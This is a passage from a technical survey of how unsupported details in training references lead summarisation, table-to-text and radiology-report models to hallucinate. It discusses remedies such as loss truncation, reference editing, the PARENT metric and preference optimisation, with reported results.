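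The threshold here is the rate at which journalists leave the field out, and it doesn't depend on points for right and wrong answers. In the wedding example, if only sixty of the hundred photographers had named a town, "Leeds" would have a probability of 0.24 and leaving the town out would have 0.4, so a model that always wrote its most likely caption would name no town. Once nearly all the references contain a field, the same model fills it in every time.

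King and colleagues acknowledge that real summarisers only approximate this rule and that hallucination probably has other causes. They checked whether common values become even more common in a model's output, as they should if the model falls back on the most common value when the article gives none. BART's summaries of signings concentrated more heavily on the usual positions than the training summaries did, and the same held for short word sequences across the whole dataset. BART still wrote some of the rarer positions, and they suspect that it had learned accidental associations between those positions and other words in the articles.

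They also made up a three-sentence report of a fatal fire and wrote nine versions of it, combining three invented places with three types of building. BART's summaries got the location wrong in all nine cases. Eight added arrests or people in hospital, and three attributed the details to the police or the fire service. BBC reports of fires often contain such information, but the invented report did not.

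Models can repeat stories from their training data in the same way. Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, gave three XSum-trained models an article about the congressional inquiry into the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. All three wrote about the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, an investigation that XSum's training summaries mention several times.

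A habit like this can raise a model's score on XSum's own test set. Choubey and colleagues sorted the test articles by how many four-word sequences their references shared with the training summaries. The models produced more names that appeared in the reference but not in the article when this overlap was higher. For REINA, a model that looks up a similar training summary before it writes, the share of such names more than tripled between the lowest and highest overlap. These names matched the references because the training and test articles came from the same years and often covered the same events. The same habit produces errors when an article is about a later event.

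#### The contrast with CNN and the Daily Mail

The combined CNN/Daily Mail dataset uses the bullet-point highlights that accompany an article as its reference summary and leaves the article whole. When King and colleagues read twenty examples from each dataset, they found no support for 17.8% of the words in XSum's references, compared with 1.6% in CNN/Daily Mail's.

BART trained on CNN/Daily Mail rarely invents anything. In *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, Marfurt and Henderson (2022) counted 57 hallucinated words out of about 15,700 (0.4%) in human annotations of 250 of its summaries. Only 9.2% of the summaries contained any. Cao and colleagues found that about 30% of the details they checked in BART's XSum summaries had no support in the article. The first rate counts words and the second counts details, and part of the gap comes from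 copying, since a model that mostly lifts sentences from the article has few occasions to invent. But both sets of summaries come from BART, so the references it was trained on are the obvious place to look for the difference.

### A summariser that can decline

King and colleagues changed how BART generates text without changing its training. Their decoder, Pinocchio, runs eight checks on each word that beam search proposes. Some test whether the model is confident, others test whether the part of the article it is attending to contains the word or something similar, and the rest test whether the word is too common to matter. If a word fails all eight, Pinocchio rejects it and tries another. If every candidate fails, it deletes the previous word and tries again, and after repeated failures it can return no summary.

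Forbidding a word isn't always enough. For example, where an article uses "Mr" or "Ms" with a surname, the XSum reference always includes a first name, and BART had learned this pattern so well that it could hardly write a name any other way. King and colleagues therefore added a rule that replaces an unsupported first name with "Mr" or "Ms".

On XSum's test set, Pinocchio declined to summarise 26% of the articles. Human annotators judged 42.2% of a sample of its summaries fully consistent with the article, against 28.7% for BART, a relative gain of 47%. On a second dataset of scientific concepts, the gain was 89%. Even though it declined some articles, Pinocchio produced more fully consistent summaries than BART, about 89 from the 211 articles it summarised against about 81 from BART's 282. Average fluency fell slightly, from 4.79 to 4.65 out of 5.

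ROUGE-1 also fell, from 44.2 to 43.1, on the articles that Pinocchio summarized. King and colleagues attribute this to the loss of stock phrases that BART had learned from the references and filled with guesses. The comparison still favors Pinocchio because it leaves out the articles it refused to summarize. If each refusal scored zero, Pinocchio's average over the whole test set would be about 32, against BART's 44.4, and a developer choosing by ROUGE-1 would keep the model that guesses.

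Pinocchio is a patch for one model. Its designers set the thresholds by inspecting about twenty examples per dataset, and in early trials the same settings did not work for PEGASUS, another summariser. Even with Pinocchio, more than half of the XSum summaries contained something the article did not support.

### Changing what the model learns from

A developer can also remove the references that teach a model to add facts. The simplest filter drops every training example whose reference names something the article doesn't, which discards much of XSum. In *CaPE*, Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) applied a filter of this type that kept 50,270 of 204,017 examples. BART trained on these scored 41.7 on ROUGE-1 instead of 45.7, and its summaries contained 42.6% of the names and other entities in the references instead of 53.7%. Some of the lost entities would have been guesses, but the discarded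 references also included useful examples of how to choose and phrase the main point.

#### Loss truncation

Loss truncation works without a tool for recognising unsupported facts. Kang and Hashimoto developed it in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020), using Gigaword, a dataset of news articles and their headlines. They read 300 headlines and found that 35% contained a fact missing from the text, such as a "Thursday" in a headline about Microsoft. These headlines were harder for a trained model to predict, with an average log loss (the quantity that likelihood training reduces) of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text.

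To use this difference, the developer first trains the model on all the references so that it learns to write fluently. The developer then continues training while keeping a running record of recent losses, and ignores any example whose loss falls in the top fraction c.

Kang and Hashimoto trace the underlying problem to the log loss itself. It has no upper limit, and a model that gives zero probability to even one reference has an infinite loss. The model must therefore keep some probability for every sort of addition that a journalist might make. They would rather minimise the total variation distance, which measures how well an ideal judge could tell the model's text from human text and cannot exceed 1. It is hard to minimise directly, but they prove a bound. If p_ref is the distribution of all the references, p_t what remains after dropping a share c, and p̂ the model, then

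TV(p̂, p_ref)² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ p̂) + 2c + c².

So if c is small, a model that fits the remaining references well also stays close to human text as a whole. In the Gigaword experiments c was 0.6, which makes the last two terms add up to 1.56. The left-hand side cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that setting, and the support for the method comes from its results.

Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Headlines from the truncated model averaged 3.79, those from ordinary training with beam search 3.51, and the human references 3.63. The model could score higher than the references because so many of them add facts that are not in the article. The truncated model was also combined with a second step, which generated many headlines and chose from the 10% to which the model assigned the highest probability. Because the ratings cover both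 steps together, they do not show how much truncation achieved alone. The second step also made the headlines much less varied.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested the method on XSum. They also tried a fine-grained version that decides which examples to ignore from the loss on names, dates and numbers alone, and a filter that drops examples with unsupported ones:

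| Training on XSum | Summaries with an unsupported name, date or number | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| All references | 76.9% | 35.2 |
| Loss truncation | 72.6% | 36.4 |
| Fine-grained loss truncation | 75.5% | 34.5 |
| Filtered references | 69.3% | 34.8 |

None of the three remedies made a large difference, although the filter discarded 46% of the training examples. The figures may understate the remedies' potential effect, because Flores and Cohan started from a BART model that had already been trained on all of XSum. Their automatic count also seems too strict. On CNN/Daily Mail it flagged 68% of BART's summaries, compared with 9.2% in Marfurt and Henderson's data, so the differences between the rows are more reliable than the percentages.

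Truncation did so little because it relies on unsupported references having a higher loss, and Flores and Cohan found that the losses on XSum overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate the two groups. After one round of training, the average loss was 0.049 for references with unsupported entities and 0.043 for the others. For individual entities, the unsupported ones even had the lower average loss. The football example suggests why. Once a model has learned to give a position for every signing, "midfielder" is easy to predict whether or not the article supports it. Truncation removes surprising additions but leaves the predictable ones, which a model is most likely to repeat.

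The fine-grained version worked better on a dataset of medical summaries, where 20.6% of summaries had unsupported entities, compared with 42.7% under ordinary truncation. But ROUGE-L fell from 37.6 to 21.8.

#### Subtracting a model trained on the worst examples

Choubey and colleagues designed CaPE to use the bad references instead of discarding them. They start with a summariser trained on all of XSum and make two further copies. One, the expert, trains a little longer on the cleanest examples, and the other, the anti-expert, on the noisiest. A trained model is a long list of numbers, its parameters θ, so they can combine the three by arithmetic:

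θ_CaPE = θ_base + α(θ_expert − θ_anti-expert).

The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two copies share, such as fluency, and leave the difference in how much they invent. The multiplier α sets how far to move the original model in that direction.

The version with the best balance used an entailment test to choose the expert's examples and a count of unsupported entities to choose the anti-expert's. The entailment test splits a summary into grammatical links between words and checks each link against the article. With α set to keep the loss in ROUGE small, the share of summaries in which every link passed rose from 34.8% to 40.6%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 45.1. With α at 1, the share reached 48.8% and ROUGE-1 fell to 43.6. Training took about 7% longer, but writing a summary took no longer than before.

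Human readers saw much less improvement. They compared summaries from the milder version and the original for 100 XSum articles. They found the milder version's summary more consistent with the facts in 19 cases and less consistent in 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Maynez and colleagues also used their entailment classifier to pick one of the four models' finished summaries for each article. Of the summaries it picked, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% of BertS2S's, but their ROUGE-1 score was 35.9, compared with 38.4 for BertS2S. After the classifier was trained further on the annotators' judgements, 31.7% of its picks were faithful and their ROUGE-1 score was 37.3.

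### Should a summary add true facts?

All these remedies treat an unsupported detail as a fault. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, object that many such details are ordinary background knowledge, which readers need and journalists rightly provide. One news article they discuss reports a fire at the firm Plasgran in Wimblington, but doesn't give the county or say what the firm does. The reference summary describes a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire. A summariser that stayed within the article could not include either fact, though anyone could look them up.

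Dong and colleagues measured how much of this background is in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The articles contain 40.1% of the places named in XSum's reference summaries. Adding every place that Wikidata links directly to something in the article raises coverage to 59.8%, and following chains of up to three links raises it only to 60.3%. Some of the remaining places may be missing because Wikidata is incomplete, but they are all unavailable facts for a model that has only the article and Wikidata.

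They then built a system that corrects another model's summaries. It blanks out the names in a summary, and a second model with access to the database fills them in. In the fire story, the system changed the first model's "Oxfordshire" to "Cambridgeshire". For places missing from the article, the share that matched the reference rose from 68.7% to 73.4%.

But for people missing from the article, the share fell from 80.0% to 76.1%, and for organisations from 66.8% to 50.1%. Dong and colleagues suggest that Wikidata covers people and organisations less well or that the relevant fact is harder to pick out. Unlike the county a town is in, an organisation linked to a person may have no part in the story. The measure also relies on matching names, so it counts a true alternative, such as "New York City" for "Manhattan", as an error. Human judges preferred the corrected name in 26.7% of comparisons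 and the original in 22.3%, and found both wrong in 31.3%.

The case for letting a model add background knowledge is strong when the model has that knowledge. Maynez and colleagues also accept unsupported additions that are true and improve the summary. BART's "Cheltenham Town" would qualify. But its "midfielder" came from the same training, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which of the two to trust. Removing every reference with an unsupported name discourages both kinds of addition.

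Cao and colleagues tried to discourage only non-factual details. They estimated the probability of each name, date or number twice, once from the rest of the summary alone and once with the article as well. A simple classifier used the two probabilities, and whether the detail appeared in the article, to label each detail factual or non-factual. It agreed with human annotators 91% of the time. The team then ran the classifier over XSum's reference summaries and trained a summariser with a negative reward for every detail labelled non-factual.

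The journalists' details were presumably almost all true, so "non-factual" is an odd label for them. In a reference, the classifier mostly picks out details that a model would not have predicted even given the article, which is close to the definition of an unavailable fact. Reference details that a model could have supplied from general knowledge keep a positive reward.

With a moderate penalty, the share of entities in the summaries that did not appear in the article fell from 42.0% to 37.2%. True additions became slightly more common by the classifier's count, but the classifier had also supplied the training signal, so its count is not independent evidence. In the same experiments, loss truncation never brought the share of entities missing from the article below 40.6%. The moderate penalty lowered ROUGE-1 from 45.1 to 44.6. A heavier penalty reduced the share of missing entities to 32.8%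 and ROUGE-1 to 43.0.

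## Biographies written from tables: the WikiBio dataset

Deciding whether a 400-word news article supports a detail takes careful reading. The check is easier with a table, which lists its facts one by one, so researchers who generate text from tables have built the check into a score.

*Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) introduced WikiBio, a dataset of 728,321 English Wikipedia articles about people. The input is the article's infobox, the panel of facts beside the text, and the reference is the article's first sentence. Wikipedia's editors wrote these sentences to introduce people, without limiting themselves to the infobox. The sentences average 26.1 tokens, of which only 9.5 also occur in the infobox. Some of the other tokens are common words such as "was", but many carry facts.

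Dhingra and colleagues had three crowd workers judge whether a reference contained information that a reader could not infer from its table. By majority vote, 62% of the references did. The workers agreed only moderately, partly because they differed on what a reader could infer from a table.

### Why naming the wrong band pays

The infobox for Michael Dahlquist gives the dates and places of his birth and death and says that he was a drummer. Wikipedia's sentence adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the table mentions no band. Dhingra and colleagues made up three candidate sentences, each of which gives his name and dates and calls him a drummer:

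| How the sentence continues after "drummer" | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| It ends there | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

PARENT is the metric they propose. BLEU puts the invented band first, and ROUGE puts the most informative faithful sentence last.

BLEU gives this result because it penalizes short outputs. The metric takes the share of the candidate's single words that occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It then lowers the score of any candidate shorter than the reference. Before this penalty, the sentence that ends at "drummer" scores about 0.95 and the Grateful Dead sentence 0.79. But the short sentence has 17 tokens and the reference has 22, so the penalty lowers its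 score by a quarter. The Grateful Dead sentence is long enough to avoid the penalty, and its "in", "the" and "band" match the reference. BLEU therefore lowers the score more for leaving out the band than for naming the wrong one.

### How PARENT uses the table

PARENT stands for "Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table". An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and PARENT, like BLEU, uses n-grams of one to four words.

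It first gives each n-gram g a weight w(g), an estimate of the probability that the table supports it. There are two versions of this weight. In the simpler one, w(g) is the share of the n-gram's words that appear anywhere in the table. For Dahlquist, "Seattle" has a weight of 1, "Silkworm" 0 and "Seattle band" one half. The other version learns from the training data which words tend to go with which table entries, so "drums" in a table can support "drummer" in a sentence.

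Precision is the average credit that the output's n-grams earn:

credit(g) = 1 if g is in the reference, and w(g) if it is not.

In the sentence that ends with "Seattle, Washington", 18 of the 21 tokens match the reference. The table supports two more, "Washington" and the extra comma, which brings the credit to 20 out of 21. "California", "Grateful" and "Dead" are in neither the reference nor the table, so the invented sentence stays at 20 out of 23.

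Recall against the reference counts how many of its n-grams the output contains, but weights each one by w(g):

R_ref = Σ w(g) over reference n-grams found in the output / Σ w(g) over all reference n-grams.

Leaving out "Silkworm" does not lower the score, because its weight is zero. A second recall, R_table, measures how much of each table entry appears in the output, so the third candidate gets credit for a birthplace that the reference omits. PARENT combines the two recalls as R_ref^(1−λ) · R_table^λ, where λ is larger when the reference covers little of the table. On WikiBio, λ averages 0.6. The final score is the F-score of precision and the combined recall.

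This also changes when a guess pays. With a plain F-score, the break-even probability for an extra word is half the current score. With PARENT, a word that the table does not support adds nothing to recall even if it matches, so it can help only through precision. Counting single words, suppose that the output has O words with a total credit of M, and that a new unsupported word matches the reference with probability p. Average precision rises when

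(M + p) / (O + 1) > M / O, or p > M / O.

The break-even probability is roughly the current precision, so a sentence with a precision of 0.9 gains only from guesses that are more than about 90% likely to match.

### Agreement with readers

To test the metric, Dhingra and colleagues had about 500 crowd workers compare pairs of sentences for 1,100 tables, 8,800 comparisons in all. The sentences came from 16 models and from Wikipedia. Thirteen of the models were versions of one neural network with different settings, and the other three were a template and two simpler networks. The researchers then calculated how well each metric's scores correlated with the workers' preferences:

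| Metric | Four different designs | Thirteen settings of one design |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 |
| PARENT (word overlap) | 0.912 | 0.763 |

Because the figure is negative, a developer who chose settings by ROUGE would tend to choose the ones readers liked less. This is worse than the result on XSum, where ROUGE was weakly linked with faithfulness. The first column covers only four models, so small differences in it mean little. Without the weights w(g), PARENT's average correlation fell from 0.838 to 0.168.

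PARENT is much less reliable for single sentences. When workers preferred one of two sentences, PARENT agreed with them about 60% of the time and BLEU agreed 56% of the time.

The workers also preferred the best network's sentences to Wikipedia's own, partly because they were instructed to penalize a sentence for information that wasn't in the table, even if the information was true.

In the comparison of thirteen settings, BLEU's correlation was lowest when divergent references were removed from the test set, leaving only those that the tables fully supported. The remaining references omitted much of what was in the tables, and BLEU penalised models for including it.

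### Models that already know the band

If a model writes "Silkworm", PARENT gives the word full credit for precision because it is in the reference. Dhingra and colleagues accept this in a footnote because they consider a system very unlikely to produce the same extra words as the reference. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, lists such matches among the reasons to check PARENT against human judgement. These matches matter more when PARENT is used as a reward for reinforcement learning, as in *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation* (2020), because training then reinforces whatever PARENT credits.

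The assumption is reasonable for the name of a band and for networks that learned only from WikiBio. It is weaker for details with few possible values. If the reference gives a nationality that the table omits, a model that always writes "American" will often match it.

It is weaker still for a large language model that has read Wikipedia, including the reference biographies. Such a model may write "Silkworm" because it remembers Dahlquist's article. The sentence is then true and uses a fact the model knew, but it is still unfaithful to the table. A model that wrote out the whole reference from memory would beat the short faithful sentence on both precision and recall. Its score would be little evidence of how it handles the record of a person it has never read about, where the same habit of adding a band produces a fabrication.

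It is less clear how often models write from memory instead of from the input. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models sets of Czech and Slovak facts to put into sentences. Some sets were true, and in others the researchers had swapped in the wrong names, places or dates. One false set dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, although it had been told to use only the input. Such cases were rare. On a five-point scale of faithfulness, outputs for false inputs averaged only 0.049 lower than those for true ones.

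This eases the worry that models overwrite facts they are given, but WikiBio raises a different worry, that models learn to add facts from training references that do so. Kochelka and colleagues' inputs contained every fact the sentence needed, and nobody had trained the models on references that added more. The models may also not have known many of these local facts, since even the best told true, altered and fictional inputs apart only 54% of the time.

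*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the question by comparing two versions of a model that describes Wikipedia tables. One was pretrained on Wikipedia, including the sentences from which the test references came, and the other only on books. Both scored 52.6 on PARENT. On tables unlike those in the training data, human judges rated 66.6% of the Wikipedia-pretrained model's sentences faithful, compared with 74.2% of the book-pretrained model's. On tables more like the training data, the models' faithfulness did not differ significantly. Pretraining on Wikipedia did not raise the PARENT score, perhaps because annotators had already deleted unsupported details from the references.

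### Rewriting the references

Those deletions are the main idea of ToTTo, a dataset with 120,761 training examples. Parikh and colleagues paired Wikipedia tables, other than infoboxes, with sentences that seemed to describe them. An annotator highlighted the table cells that supported the sentence, deleted every phrase the cells did not support and replaced unclear pronouns with names. A second annotator then corrected the grammar. For example, a sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker mentioned both a German under-23 title and the 1995 World Championships. The table listed only international competitions, so the annotator deleted the German title.

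The result is an input-conditioned reference, which contains only what the model's input supports. The deletions changed 85.3% of the sentences and shortened the average sentence from 26.6 tokens to 15.9. Later repairs brought the average up to 17.4. Researchers have since edited medical references in a similar way.

Human judges rated 93.6% of ToTTo's references faithful but only 76.2% of the better model's sentences. Better references therefore did not make the model equally faithful. Some of the remaining errors were failures to use the table, such as writing that a motorcycle season had eight races when counting the rows gives six.

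In other cases the annotator had more information than the model. Parikh and colleagues found that 82 of 100 sampled references depended on the title of the Wikipedia page. When they left the titles out of the input, a model wrote that "Harris" played Tommy in the film *Pizza Bagel*. With the titles, it correctly named Pillarella. The reference was the same both times, but without the title the input didn't include the actor's name, and the model supplied one anyway.

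The same gap may explain a result from October 2026. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA on ToTTo, using only the highlighted cells of each table. With no examples in the prompt, LLaDA had a BLEU score of 11.3, and its sentences averaged 0.78 on an entailment classifier's measure of support by the table. With five example descriptions, BLEU rose to 22.0 and support fell to 0.52. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples produced the highest BLEU score, 24.2, but support was 0.36, compared with 0.63 for the original model at the same setting.

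In one test case, models correctly named the film *Kids in Love* but invented the actress who played Evelyn. A list of an actress's films usually appears on a page titled with her name. If the inputs lacked these titles, each example description included a name that was missing from its table, which trained LLaDA to supply a name itself. Merimi and colleagues read 30 sentences from each model and judged 47% of the original LLaDA's sentences faithful, compared with 27% of the fine-tuned version's, but 30 sentences are too few for a precise comparison.

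### Correcting the inputs

The opposite fix is to keep the reference and give the model the information it was missing. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, traced errors in sentences about politics to the input tables. In a table about a 1996 election, the highlighted cells included the losing candidate's 7.54% of the vote but not the 90% won by Eleanor Holmes Norton. Llama 2-13B attributed the 7.54% to Norton and made up 22.38% for her opponent. Once the researchers highlighted the missing cells, the model reported both results correctly.

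The researchers also split up cells that held several values and clarified confusing headers. They made the corrections by hand, one table at a time. On 210 tables, these corrections reduced factual errors by 62% for one T5 model and by 57% for a larger one. On 40 difficult tables, the reductions were 52% for Llama 2-7B and 76% for Llama 2-13B.

In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) automated this kind of repair for E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions. Each input lists up to eight attributes, such as the type of food and the price range, and crowd workers wrote the references. In about 40% of the examples, the reference adds or leaves out information. For example, one worker placed a riverside coffee shop called Cotto in the city centre. The cleaning script searched the references for phrases that express each attribute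 and changed the inputs to match, so the corrected input places Cotto in the city centre. This may be false, but that doesn't matter because the model is learning to express its input.

Dušek and colleagues trained a generator called TGen on the original data and on the cleaned data, and counted the attributes that it added, missed or got wrong. With the cleaned data, the error rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12%, while BLEU barely changed, from 66.4 to 66.2. A second generator's error rate fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%.

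Nearly all of TGen's errors were omissions. When the researchers corrected only the inputs that listed facts missing from the reference, the error rate fell to 0.53%. When they corrected only for facts the reference had added, it was 3.09%. TGen had learned to skip attributes because the workers who wrote its references skipped them, much as a summariser learns to add details because journalists add them.

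The script worked because E2E has only eight attributes and fairly predictable wording. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) describes such cleaning as effective for datasets with a moderate amount of noise. For WikiBio, a developer could add "band: Silkworm" to Dahlquist's table before training. But after training, every new musician's table would also need the band, and somebody would have to look it up.

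### Labelling the training examples

Filippova left WikiBio's tables and references unchanged. She sorted the training examples into five groups by how much of the reference the table did not support, and put a tag for the group in front of each table. The model learned what kind of sentence went with each tag. When it wrote new sentences, she always gave it the tag for the least unsupported content.

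She tried two ways of measuring that content. The simpler one is the share of the reference's words that do not occur in the table. It counts every paraphrase and inference as unsupported, including "footballer" for a man whose table lists only his clubs.

The second method compares two models trained on the same sentences, one with the tables and one without. Suppose a table says that someone is a writer but gives no nationality, and the reference calls her "a French writer". After "is a", the model with the table predicts "writer", while the other gives some probability to any nationality. Filippova counted a word as unsupported if the model with the table failed to predict it and the model without the table gave it a higher probability.

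Human judges rated sentences for 200 tables. The last row shows an earlier model by other researchers that had the best published BLEU score on WikiBio:

| Model | Faithful | Table cells covered | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51% | 4.5 | 41.0 | 75.9 | 51.8 |
| Tag from word overlap | 76% | 4.3 | 36.5 | 79.5 | 51.7 |
| Tag from two models | 66% | 4.5 | 36.1 | 78.5 | 50.9 |
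| Earlier model with best BLEU | 41% | 4.7 | 45.4 | 74.0 | 52.8 |

Both tags made the sentences considerably more faithful, and the second did so without reducing the number of facts covered. A developer choosing by BLEU would still have rejected both and picked the least faithful model in the table. That model also has the best overall PARENT score, because its wider coverage outweighs its lower precision. PARENT precision alone ranks the four models in the same order as the human judges did.

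The word-overlap tag may have produced more faithful sentences because it catches additions that the second method misses. If the model that sees the table has learned to write "American" by default, it predicts the word correctly whenever the reference contains it, so the second method doesn't count the word as unsupported. Loss truncation missed the same kind of addition on XSum.

Keeping the noisy examples was also better than discarding them. A model trained on only the cleanest fifth of the data had a BLEU score of 31.9 and covered less of the tables.

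A newer method, *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), generates its own bad examples. It fine-tunes a model on half of the training data, then has that model describe the tables in the other half. The original model, which cannot see the table, chooses roughly half of the words instead. The resulting sentences are fluent but contain details the table doesn't support, and a second round of training teaches the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference text over these sentences.

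Five people compared SCOPE's sentences with those from ordinary fine-tuning for 125 ToTTo tables. They judged SCOPE's sentence more faithful in 40.0% of cases and less faithful in 15.2%. SCOPE still treats the reference as the right answer, which is safer with ToTTo's edited references than with divergent ones. Even so, with Llama 2-7B on XSum, an automatic score of how well the article supports the summary rose from 56 to 65, while ROUGE-L fell from 34.9 to 27.6.

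## Chest X-ray reports that cite scans the model never saw

Radiologists routinely compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, and their reports often include phrases such as "unchanged from prior". The radiologist's statement is true because it is based on both scans, but a model that drafts these reports often receives only the current image and has no information about what the earlier one showed.

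Most of the research uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images with the radiologists' free-text reports. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched the reports for 18 words that usually signal a comparison, such as "unchanged", "stable", "prior" and "again". At least one appeared in 76.3% of the reports. This probably overestimates how many reports make a comparison, because "change", the most common of the 18, also occurs in phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine", which describe a single image. But in *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) had a language model judge whether reports made a comparison, and found a similar rate of about 75%.

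Models trained on these reports include comparisons about as often as radiologists do. Bannur and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, trained one version of their model without the earlier scan, the earlier report or the radiologist's note of which scans had been consulted. In tests on 2,181 cases, 75.8% of its reports still mentioned a comparison. They trained another version without the side view of the chest or the note listing which views the hospital took. Its reports mentioned a side view 36.1% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the radiologists' reports. The models had learned how often radiologists mention these images, just as the captioner in the wedding example learned how often photographers name a town.

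These inventions can harm patients. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a false "stable" can delay treatment and a false "worsening" can lead to unnecessary procedures. An invented comparison can also replace useful information. A doctor can make sense of "Heart size is stable" by looking up the previous report, but can't tell from that sentence alone whether the heart is enlarged. A model that writes it after seeing one image has made a comparison it had no basis for, and has left out the heart's actual size, which the image might have shown.

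### Editing the reports

Ramesh and colleagues removed the comparisons from the references. They edited 103 reports by hand and used them to train a classifier called GILBERT, which marks each word of a report as "keep" or "remove". They also tried having GPT-3 rewrite the sentences. Running GPT-3 on every sentence would have cost an estimated $92,000, or $16,560 if another classifier first picked out the sentences with comparisons. GILBERT was cheaper and agreed better with the hand-edited reports, with an F-score of 0.84 against GPT-3's 0.56. It cut comparison keywords in the dataset by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. The edited reports are available as *CXR-PRO* (2022).

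Deleting words sometimes leaves broken sentences. For example, "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" became "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." The original sentence didn't describe how the contours looked, so a program that reads only the report cannot repair the broken one.

For the test set, a radiologist and two medical students edited about 2,200 reports themselves. They could delete a phrase such as "no interval change from prior CT", but they had to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart's current state. This was stricter than the editing that produced ToTTo's references, because the editors had to add missing facts as well as delete unsupported ones.

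Ramesh and colleagues then retrained a report-writing system on the edited reports and compared it with the same system trained on the originals. The gains on the expert-edited test set were modest. The best BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, rose from 0.229 to 0.235. The best RadGraph F1, which measures overlap between the clinical findings in two reports, rose from 0.108 to 0.111. Ramesh and colleagues call the BERTScore gain a 2.57% absolute improvement, but 2.57% is the relative improvement.

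The system searches a collection of existing reports for the text that best fits the image, so it cannot produce comparisons if the collection contains none. A model that writes its own sentences can still produce a phrase that editors have removed from most of its references.

### Penalising the comparisons

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, tested edited references on a model that writes its own sentences. They first trained it on MIMIC-CXR, then had GPT-4 edit 19,806 of the training reports line by line. GPT-4 kept lines that made no comparison. It rewrote comparisons that also described the current image, changing "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present", and deleted lines such as "Cardiac size is unchanged", which give no definite description of the current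 image. The team released the paired originals and edits as *ReXPref-Prior* (2024).

They used the edited reports in two ways. Plain fine-tuning continued the likelihood training on the edited versions alone. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used both versions and trained the model to prefer the edited one. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which this training has raised the log-probability of a report y. The loss for each pair is

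L = −log σ(β[Δ(edited) − Δ(original)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the edited report becomes more probable relative to the original.

Most lines in the original are fine, but this loss lowers their probability as well as the probability of the comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also tried versions that multiply the log-probabilities of the unaffected lines by a weight γ. With γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with γ = 0 only the edited lines count.

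They tested each model on 1,383 cases and counted lines containing any of 43 terms associated with comparisons. A radiologist or a radiology resident also reviewed the reports for 33 of the cases and recorded major errors, meaning those likely to affect the patient's care:

| Training | Flagged lines per report | Reports with a flagged line | Reports with a major error (33 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
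| Original model | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Plain fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

The word count is only approximate. For example, one of the 43 terms is "lower", which also appears in "lower lobe". In the expert review, the automatic count averaged 0.76 comparisons per report, while the reviewers' count averaged 0.63. But the reviewers' counts showed the same pattern, with 0.97 lines per report for both the original and the fine-tuned model and 0.30 for DPO with γ = 0.5.

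#### Why plain fine-tuning failed

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone cannot stop the invented comparisons and that the DPO loss is necessary. Their experiment does not show this, because the edited reports still contained many comparisons. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the flagged lines, reducing the average from 2.95 to 1.17 per report. In one case it deleted the mention of an earlier X-ray but kept "increased opacity", which still implies a comparison.

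The average edited report has 1.17 flagged lines, so a model that writes 1.28 is close to what one would expect. The fine-tuning did have an effect, raising RadGraph F1 from 0.20 to 0.26. A fairer test would use references with no comparisons.

DPO can work with incomplete editing because it learns from the difference between the two versions. If GPT-4 missed a comparison, it appears in both versions and its effects on the loss largely cancel out. If GPT-4 removed the comparison, it appears only in the original, and training makes it less probable. Plain fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every comparison that GPT-4 missed.

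#### The cost of the strongest suppression

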